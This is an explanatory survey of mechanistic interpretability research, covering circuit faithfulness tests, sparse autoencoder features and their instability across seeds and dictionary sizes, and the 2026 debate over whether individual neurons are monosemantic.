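*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced the faithfulness percentage with statistical tests, since no percentage is obviously high enough. The paper examined six circuits: two that Tracr compiled, the indirect-object circuit, and published circuits for induction, completing Python documentation and predicting a later year.

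Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit. Under equivalence, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score on a random prompt. Under independence, the scores of the model without the circuit should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores. Under minimality, every connection in the circuit should be less dispensable than one from a randomly added path.

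The compiled circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the documentation circuit passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit and the circuit for years failed all three. About 20 per cent of the indirect-object circuit's connections could be removed with little effect on its faithfulness. This does not contradict the original minimality result, because Wang's team tested heads and Shi's team tested connections. A pass on equivalence or independence is weaker evidence than a failure, because it means only that the test detected no difference. Shi's team did not study how often their tests miss a real difference.

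They also compared the circuits with random ones. They count any subgraph that links input to output as a circuit, so a circuit can be random, though under Wang's definition a "random circuit" would be almost a contradiction. The indirect-object circuit did well in this comparison. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 per cent as large as the model, and deleting it did more harm than deleting a random circuit of the same size.

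Beating chance is a modest result, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Deletion tests can also give misleading results. When Shi's team used replacement values from altered sentences, deleting the indirect-object circuit did more damage than deleting the whole model. This did not happen when they used zeros.

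### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit could pass every test against chance while other circuits pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

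They ran every possible circuit in this network as if it were a network of its own, and 85 made no errors. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, accepting any reading consistent with the activations. Each circuit had about 536 acceptable readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000. They also tried the opposite strategy, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under intervention. Two different algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

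As the size of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000. No trained network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

These totals overstate the number of meaningfully different explanations, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should disqualify an entirely different explanation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain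 why.

When several explanations fit a model's behavior, someone who wants to predict or control the model can use any that does so reliably, but someone who claims to have found *the* mechanism needs a reason to prefer it to the others. For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines "circuit non-uniqueness" on a task as the existence of two different circuits that are both faithful. The "strong" form also requires that the two circuits overlap little.

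### Readable circuits that the model does not use

Some researchers hoped to train models whose circuits would be easier to find. In 2025 Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights are zero. They then pruned the models, searching for a small set of parts that could do a particular task with everything else deleted. The resulting circuits were small and readable.

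A researcher who repeated the work in 2026 on newly trained models mostly confirmed this. The sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two tasks, and some of the sparse models did on a third. But several checks suggested that the circuits did not describe what the models had been doing before pruning.

The first check used a task the model had no reason to learn: continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for similar accuracy on the real task of choosing "he" or "she". A method that only uncovered existing mechanisms should have found no circuit for the nonsense task. A search over thousands of possible deletions may find some whose side effects happen to produce the required answer.

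Another check used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun, "him" or "her", matched the first name. During pruning the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The larger model was right 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same sex, so it could not have relied on the second method. But many of the 77 pruning runs that performed well enough to keep produced circuits that did rely on it, and these circuits put almost no probability on the right pronoun when both people had the same sex. Some nodes also responded to women's names in the circuit but to men's names in the original model.

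The models and tasks were small, and most of the experiments replaced deleted values with zeros rather than averages, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. The results are stronger evidence against this pruning method than against sparse training. They also show that a circuit can match the model's performance on the chosen prompts without matching its computation, although the word "faithfulness" is used for both.

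### A common benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), aims to make results comparable by fixing the choices in advance. It supplies four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It fixes the models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and pairs each prompt with an altered prompt that supplies the replacement values. Researchers upload their results, and the benchmark scores them on private test data.

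In the first track, methods compete to find circuits. The formula for faithfulness now has a floor:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) ÷ (full model − empty),

where each term is a logit difference and "empty" is the model with every part replaced. If the empty model scored −3, an invented figure, Wang's 3.10 and 3.56 would give 6.10 ÷ 6.56, or 93 per cent instead of 87.

Mueller and colleagues observed that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the parts of a model that help it do a task, and finding all the parts that affect its performance, including those that hurt it. Negative name movers belong in a circuit only for the second goal. The team proposed a measure for each goal, both based on a curve of faithfulness across circuits of many sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR), for the first goal, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model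 distance (CMD), for the second, is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

The method with the best average on both measures was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters without deleting them one at a time. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Deleting each connection individually scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, another small model. Mueller's team had to use fewer examples for this method because it is slow, and the effects of single deletions may not predict the effect of deleting many connections together.

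They also trained a model to contain a known indirect-object circuit, so that they could check methods against it. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The overall winner scored 0.71. A simpler form of attribution patching, which had a much worse CMD of 0.29 on GPT-2 small, scored 0.78. Ranking these methods by faithfulness therefore gave a different order from ranking them by how well they recovered the known circuit, though one artificial model is weak evidence.

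The second track concerns where a model stores an intermediate step of a calculation. In 17 + 25, for instance, a 1 carries over from the units, while in 30 + 47 nothing carries. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carry, inserting the value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method overall, distributed alignment search, learns from labelled examples which directions in a vector hold the intermediate value. At the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, its interventions had the predicted result 99 per cent of the time for the answer to an easy science question, but only 65 per cent of the time for the carry. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain coordinates of the model's vectors.

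*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported benchmark results for eight circuit-finding methods entered by three outside teams. Several matched or beat the earlier methods. One method, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5. A paper that tested only one model would have missed this failure to transfer. Another method, which combines several others, raised the best CPR on GPT-2 small from 2.30 to 2.43. Circuits with a CPR that high favor the right name by a much wider margin than the full model does, so they cannot also closely reproduce its behavior. The same method's CMD of 0.03 must come from a different selection of connections.

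A common metric can therefore show which method does better under stated conditions, but not whether those conditions are the right ones. Mueller's team say that the altered prompts and the metric both help define the task. They expected circuits found with the benchmark's own kind of replacement to score best, and those circuits did. The two measures also don't test completeness. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses both and adds a third, called "kill", which measures the damage done by deleting the circuit, because other parts of the model may compensate when it is gone.

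Researchers also haven't all adopted the same formula. *MechRL* (2026) compares the full probability distributions of the circuit and the model, whereas MIB compares the scores of two answers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses MIB's formula but with average values as replacements. It also defines "completeness" by the effect of deleting the whole circuit, a much easier test than the search over subsets that Wang's circuit failed. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several checks side by side, on the grounds that changing the kind of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods.

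## Sparse autoencoders and the meaning of "feature"

The circuit in GPT-2 small consists of whole attention heads, and one head can carry many kinds of information. To describe the information itself, researchers look for smaller units called features. Single neurons were the obvious candidates. Some neurons respond to one thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but many respond to a mixture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered superposition as an explanation: a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This explanation does not settle what a feature is, and researchers have given at least five definitions.

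### One drawing, five definitions

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) contains an example that, slightly extended, shows how the definitions differ. A network processes drawings of circles, squares and triangles, each in red, green or blue. Suppose it stores colour and shape separately, so that its activations for a blue square are the sum of a "blue" vector and a "square" vector. Later layers use the colour to determine one word of a caption and the shape to determine another.

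| A feature is | What counts as a feature in the example |
|---|---|
| A property of the input | "Blue", "square", "blue square", "has corners" and anything else someone can name |
| A property to which a large enough network would reliably give a neuron | Nobody knows without training larger networks: perhaps the six colours and shapes, perhaps the nine combinations |
| A direction in activation space | Infinitely many directions, including the six vectors and their nine sums |
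| A primitive of the network's algorithm | The colours and the shapes, because later layers use them separately |
| Whatever a sparse autoencoder learns | Six units or nine, depending on the size of the autoencoder |

Most papers combine these definitions. Leask and colleagues start from properties of the input but require them to be interpretable and computed by the model. Elhage's team tentatively suggested the definition based on a larger network, which is hard to apply because that network may not exist. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take a more permissive approach in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They define a feature as "simply a subspace", meaning a direction, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart, and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. They complain that papers use the same word for different quantities, which makes the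 results hard to compare.

The definition by algorithm comes closest to what reverse engineers want to find, but using it requires already knowing the algorithm. The definition by autoencoder is the only one of the five that comes with a procedure anyone can run, but that procedure could identify the wrong thing. To guard against this, Leask's team call the units an autoencoder learns "latents" and reserve "feature" for what researchers hope to find. Here the learned units are called "items" because they are the items of a dictionary.

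### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

A researcher first runs the model on a large body of text and records the activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Each recording is a vector x. The autoencoder then does two things with it. Its encoder computes an activation f for each of the m items in the dictionary, where m is usually much larger than the number of entries in x:

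f = max(0, Wx + c)

Its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the items' directions d, plus a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to make the following loss small, on average over the recordings:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active item; the number λ sets how strongly. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of items at once, and none would need to mean anything. The directions must have length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

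In the example with the drawings, let the vectors for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and stand at right angles, and leave out the constant b. A dictionary of six items can rebuild the blue square exactly by giving "blue" and "square" an activation of 1 each, which adds 2λ to the loss. A dictionary of nine items can have one item for each combination of colour and shape. Its item for "blue square" points halfway between the two vectors and rebuilds their sum with an activation of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower loss if it learns the nine combinations, even though the network stores colour and shape separately.

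Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and enforce sparsity directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest activations for each vector and sets the rest to zero. There is still an incentive to combine, because one item for "blue square" takes up one of the k places, while separate items for "blue" and "square" take up two. (Transcoders, a related design, learn to predict a layer's output from its input.) In all these autoencoders, the loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few items, but no term measures whether a person can understand an item. The standard loss also doesn't measure how later layers use the activations.

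### "Towards Monosemanticity"

Sparse autoencoders became a leading method after October 2023, when Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied them to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The team had first tried to prevent such mixtures by training models in which very few neurons are active at a time. This failed even when only one neuron could be active, and a small calculation explains why. Suppose four situations, A to D, are equally common and each is followed by a different token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can predict the token with certainty in that case (a loss of 0) but must divide its probability among three tokens in the others (a loss of ln 3). The average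 loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always divides its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training thus favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

The team left the model unchanged and trained autoencoders on eight billion recordings of its neurons. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary, ranging in size from 512 to 131,072 items, and the team studied one with 4,096 items in detail. They mainly claimed that several items were specific causal units that did not correspond to any neuron, that the typical item was interpretable, and that together the items accounted for a substantial part of what the layer does. They also reported that an item in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and that similar items appear in different models.

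The paper was more careful about defining features than its reputation suggests. The team took an "agnostic position" on whether models really consist of features or features are only a convenient description, though they saw the similarity of features across models as a sign that features have some existence of their own. They also said they had found no satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder was working.

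Elhage's team had hoped for more in 2022, when they wrote of a method to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might one day let someone verify that a model will never lie. Such a guarantee would require a complete list of features, and two people who compile one independently should get the same list.

### Changing the random seed

A sparse autoencoder's weights start as random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in this seed. Each had 32,768 dictionary items and was trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

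The items come in no particular order, so the two dictionaries first have to be matched, and the result depends on the matching rule. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the items one to one in the way that maximizes their average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They matched the items twice, once by the encoder's vectors and once by the decoder's, and counted an item as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

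By this rule, the two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their items. Larger dictionaries from Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 items each, shared 30 per cent. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the items in a given dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared items were harder to describe on average than the shared ones, but some had excellent descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its partner in the other dictionary was an unrelated item for fragments of words. A researcher with only one dictionary could not tell that training with another seed might not have produced this item.

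Autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty overlapped much more than TopK ones, and earlier studies had found more than 90 per cent agreement for small sparsity-penalty dictionaries on GPT-2. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. Another team had used a public collection of autoencoders to match items between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, so the match may partly reflect the common starting point.

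### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask's team asked whether the items form a "canonical" set, which by their definition is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no item divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 items, and on two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

To test completeness, they added items from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. An item that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there. Trying every combination would take too long, so the team sorted items by their cosine similarity to the nearest item in the smaller dictionary, using 0.7 as the cutoff for GPT-2. Of the 1,536 items in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 fell below the cutoff. One of them responds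 to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary has no similar item. Adding items from below the cutoff generally improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information and not just described it more coarsely.

To test atomicity, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first and checked whether each direction was itself a sum of a few others. An item for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. These parts resembled the items that a small dictionary learns directly from GPT-2. Given descriptions of the parts and five items to choose from, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the matching item 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

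The result on atomicity is weaker than the one on completeness. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the items are not just the sums of their parts. Even if the direction for "Einstein" can be written as a sum, a network could still use it as a single unit, just as it could use "blue square". Settling this would require evidence of how later layers use the direction. Leask and colleagues conclude only that no single size gives a canonical set, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

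### An untrained network

Researchers usually judge the items in a dictionary by how readable they are. A dictionary is too large to inspect by hand, so they have a language model read passages in which an item is active and describe the item. They then use another prompt to test whether the description predicts where the item is active in other passages, and score the item on the result. This procedure is called automated interpretation.

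In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) created a null baseline by replacing the weights of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar size. This removed everything the models had learned. In many settings, especially with the larger models, autoencoders trained on the randomized models had readability scores close to those of autoencoders trained on the original models.

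The scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector. The readable items therefore probably arise because, even in a scrambled network, the same token always starts from the same vector, and an autoencoder can find an item for it. A description such as "the word 'bank'" is easy to write and confirm, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned to compute.

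Trained and scrambled networks did differ on another measure Heap's team calculated, how widely each item's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while in the scrambled models most items stayed tied to one token or a few. The team stress that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, but they object to treating a high average score as proof. This objection has limits, because Bricken's team had found that the scores did separate trained from random networks with one layer, and an earlier study of models that play board games found much more meaningful structure in the trained ones.

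### A transfer test on Llama

In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million items. It reported that one item responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and that raising or lowering an item's activation could steer what the model wrote. Outsiders cannot rerun this work because the model's weights are not public. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) instead ran a transfer test on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using a public set of autoencoders with 32,768 items for each of the model's 32 layers.

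The basic results replicated. An item in layer 18 with the automatic label "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to "coffee" and "espresso", and to their equivalents in German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences that ranged from irrelevant to directly about coffee. The model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when it wasn't steered, and with coffee when the item's activation was increased.

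Steering worked less well once Ronge and colleagues varied the conditions:

- **Layer.** Steering worked best in the middle of the network. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.
- **Strength.** The unsteered model named baseball as its favourite sport. With a tennis item at strength 1 it named soccer, and only at strength 2 did it name tennis. An item for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5, tea at 6 and faulty grammar at 8.
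- **Context.** An item labelled as referring to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to the word "coffee" alone. It responded to what follows "cup of" or "drank", including poison.

The labels were also unreliable. An item in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", so it also responded to "coffin". When the team suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Two items in other layers had the same label but behaved differently. Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96 per cent of tokens.

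Not all of these failures count against the autoencoder. The "coff" item responds to the same letters that it affects when someone steers with it, so only its description is wrong. The tennis item is more troubling because its label seems right, yet steering with it still changed the output in an unexpected way. Ronge's team chose their examples by hand, so they cannot say how common such failures are. Their model and dictionaries were also much smaller than Anthropic's, and Claude's items may fail less often. The team replies that even a few easily found failures are concerning in a safety tool, and recommends judging an item by how reliably it changes the output instead of by what it seems to represent.

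### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose respond to the problem of uniqueness by dropping the claim that a dictionary is unique. They call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features that the model truly uses. In the example with the drawings, the nine combinations are a good way to sort the inputs for checking the network's behaviour case by case, even though the network itself works with colours and shapes.

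This defence works for someone who wants to steer a model or flag a certain kind of text, because they can test whether an item does that job, and it does not matter that another seed would have produced a different item. But it does not support claims that a model lacks a feature. If a dictionary has no item for deception, the model may still represent deception, because another seed or a larger dictionary might have found such an item. Accepting the defence therefore means giving up the safety guarantee that made a complete list attractive.

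Some results make the instability look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 items, and calculated how often each item reappeared. About 52 per cent of the items were "stable", with a close match in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 per cent were "unstable", with a match in at most 5 per cent. Stable items mattered most for the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Deleting unstable items barely affected either, even when the team deleted four times as many of them to compensate for their lower activity. Unstable items also tended to respond to fragments of words and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings.

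The unstable items lay mostly in a smaller region of the activation space, and this region was nearly the same across seeds. Similarly, two pairs of axes drawn on a sheet of paper can have no axis in common and still describe the same sheet. Gerasimov's team reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but divided up the plane differently each time. In such a case the reproducible finding is the plane, which would count as a feature under Joshi's definition by subspace but not under a definition by single directions.

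The share of stable items fell sharply on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though automated interpretation could still give the items high scores. Researchers can therefore use recurrence across seeds as a check against items that are readable but meaningless. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty were the most stable, with 81 per cent stable items and almost no unstable ones, but they captured less of the variation in the activations than TopK did at a similar sparsity (83 per cent compared with 89 per cent).

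Other results from the same year weaken this defence, because they question the evidence that dictionaries are useful for the reason researchers suppose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at random values, or kept close to them. If the learned directions matter, these autoencoders should do much worse than normal ones. They did about as well, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for readability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few dictionary items, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to what the model recalls. This fits earlier results on the MIB benchmark, where sparse autoencoders showed no advantage over plain coordinates.

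In one version, the directions only had to stay near their random starting points. They could turn by up to about 37 degrees, and the encoder was free to learn, so this version was far from random and the comparison with it is less damning than it sounds. Still, if directions kept near random ones do almost as well, the scores can't establish that training has discovered the model's own directions.

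Korznikov's team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and gave the autoencoders dictionaries of exactly 3,200 items. Four designs each captured about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. One of those three was JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each item. In Gerasimov's experiments on GPT-2, JumpReLU had been more stable than TopK, with about 3 per cent unstable items against 10. The two experiments used different data, so their rankings are not strictly comparable, but they give no reason to assume that the most reproducible dictionary is also the closest to the true features.

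## Are single neurons "clean"? The dispute of 2026

Everyone who has a model's weights has the same neurons, whereas a dictionary of features changes with the seed and size of the autoencoder that learns it. Researchers turned from neurons to dictionaries because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had largely misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of it. He estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job.

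If that is right, researchers can study a network directly instead of training a second network to take it apart. By the end of November, Goodfire, two researchers at Anthropic and an outside group had each published relevant measurements, though they did not all measure the same thing.

### Neurons with two poles

In the simplest networks a neuron's activation is never negative. Many current language models use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second sum u:

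activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU leaves a large positive g almost unchanged and turns a large negative g into nearly zero. With invented values g = 4 and u = −2, the activation is about −7.9. With g = −4 and the same u, it is only about 0.14 because the gate is closed. When the gate is open, the neuron adds a positive multiple of a fixed vector w to the stream if u is positive, and a positive multiple of −w if u is negative.

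Cammarata counts a neuron's two poles, its positive and negative activations, as separate units, and this choice affects the result. If every neuron has two poles and 90 per cent of all poles have one main job, then between 80 and 90 per cent of neurons have two such poles. Even those neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign.

### Where the 90 per cent comes from

The estimate comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were "not yet understood". He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

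Cammarata writes in a note that the estimate varies with the threshold for weak activations, the neuron's depth in the network, the density of smaller circuits and "what you view as 'one thing'". The threshold makes a big difference. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose, using invented figures, that its activation peaks at 10 and is 6 or more for the Titanic, 3 for other voyages and 1.5 for steam engines. Counting only activations above half the peak gives one job, while counting all those above a tenth of the peak gives three related ones. A percentile rule could give a different answer again, because it sets how many activations count rather than how strong they must be.

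Cammarata opposes applying one rule to all neurons and prefers to use each neuron's own range. In the small sets he has examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures at strong activations. He gave a headline figure mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he doesn't think much depends on it.

The 90 per cent is therefore a rough summary of many judgements, without an operational definition. A second team could study the same neurons, judge them by a different standard and report a very different figure without either team being wrong. Comparisons with earlier results are just as uncertain, because the models, the tools and the standard of success have all changed since 2023. That year, Bricken's team gave the median neuron of their one-layer model a readability score of 0 out of 14, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found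 only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

### Arbitrary mixtures or related ones

Cammarata disputes superposition as well as the count. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains why the two are separate. Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron responds to unrelated concepts, and superposition is one possible explanation. A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If two neurons represent one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), the first neuron responds to both, although there are no more features than neurons.

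According to the superposition account, a network that has run out of neurons represents several things with the same neuron, even if they are unrelated. Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones, each of which can lead to others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the mixture was arbitrary.

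Cammarata's main evidence comes from image recognition. When researchers first studied the network InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Because the new version was no larger, a shortage of neurons cannot by itself explain why the original neurons were so hard to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, instead of mixing unrelated things as one would expect from superposition.

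Earlier work on artificial data also found that some of the mixing was avoidable. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) made small networks more monosemantic without increasing their loss, just by changing which of several possible solutions the training arrived at.

Cammarata also withdraws a finding of his own. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and the field came to treat it as a standard example of superposition. They supposed that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit with the right shape. The first claim is unusually easy to check because it concerns particular connections in one network.

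Claims that two things are "related" are harder to check. The most famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape they share. That may be right, but people can find a resemblance between almost any two things. As a null baseline, raters could look for links in a mix of random pairs of concepts and pairs that share a neuron, without knowing which are which. The "do it yourself" example is more convincing than the V shape because it rests on the order in which the neuron acquired its functions during training.

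### Five criteria and a neuron that adds "John"

In toy models with known features, researchers can define monosemanticity numerically. Jermyn and colleagues did so with a threshold of 0.999, which they called arbitrary. In a language model, nobody has a list of the true features, so researchers have to decide in some other way whether a neuron has one meaning.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, distinguishes five criteria that researchers use to judge whether a neuron is "clean". Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (L28 n2760), an example from Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), shows how far these criteria can diverge. It fires in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token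 "John".

| A unit is monosemantic if it | L28 n2760 |
|---|---|
| Fires on a coherent set of inputs | Fails if one sorts the inputs by subject, but may pass if one sorts them by the word that comes next |
| Reliably detects a particular concept | Unknown from two prompts, which can't show how often it fires when "John" does not follow, or stays silent when it does |
| Has behaviour that a short description covers | Passes with "adds 'John'" |
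| Plays a single causal role | Passes if the role is to make "John" more likely |
| Cannot be split into smaller components | Fails if one counts the program and the evangelist separately |

How clean the neuron looks depends largely on whether a researcher examines what makes it fire or what it writes. An existing automated description of when L28 n2760 activates does not mention "John". Cammarata had a similar problem with the Titanic neuron. Some of its apparently unrelated functions turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which his tool had missed because it examined only the preceding text.

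*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* treats only two of the five criteria as constitutive, meaning that they make up what monosemanticity is. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation "at the chosen level of grain". The other three either provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic or describe properties that make it easier for people to understand.

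How to classify L28 n2760 depends on the phrase about grain. Splitting the neuron's activity into a software part and a biblical part adds little to an explanation of why the model outputs the token "John", because both parts push towards that token. The split is useful for explaining how the model recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel, or for changing that fact without affecting what the model knows about password crackers, because different information in the two prompts makes the neuron fire. The same neuron can therefore be monosemantic for the first purpose and polysemantic for the second.

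The causal criterion is informative only if a researcher has to show that later parts of the model use a pole's contribution as one variable. Every neuron writes along one fixed vector, so every pole always pushes the stream in the same direction. If that were enough for a "single causal role", all poles would pass.

### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, judged neurons by their contribution to the output. They read each contribution with the Jacobian lens, which translates internal vectors into tokens, and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They used these methods to re-examine three common objections to studying single neurons.

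One objection is that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. L28 n2760 would not be an exception, because it adds one concept in each case. Its sign is not a problem either, because its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it has one pole and writes along −w.

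This figure is a share of sampled cases rather than of poles, so it does not confirm Cammarata's estimate. It also does not count against a neuron that it fires on ten unrelated subjects, provided that what it adds can be read as one concept each time. The 1 per cent is the more useful figure for understanding what a neuron did to a particular answer, but anyone who wants to use the neuron to detect a certain subject needs to know about everything that makes it fire.

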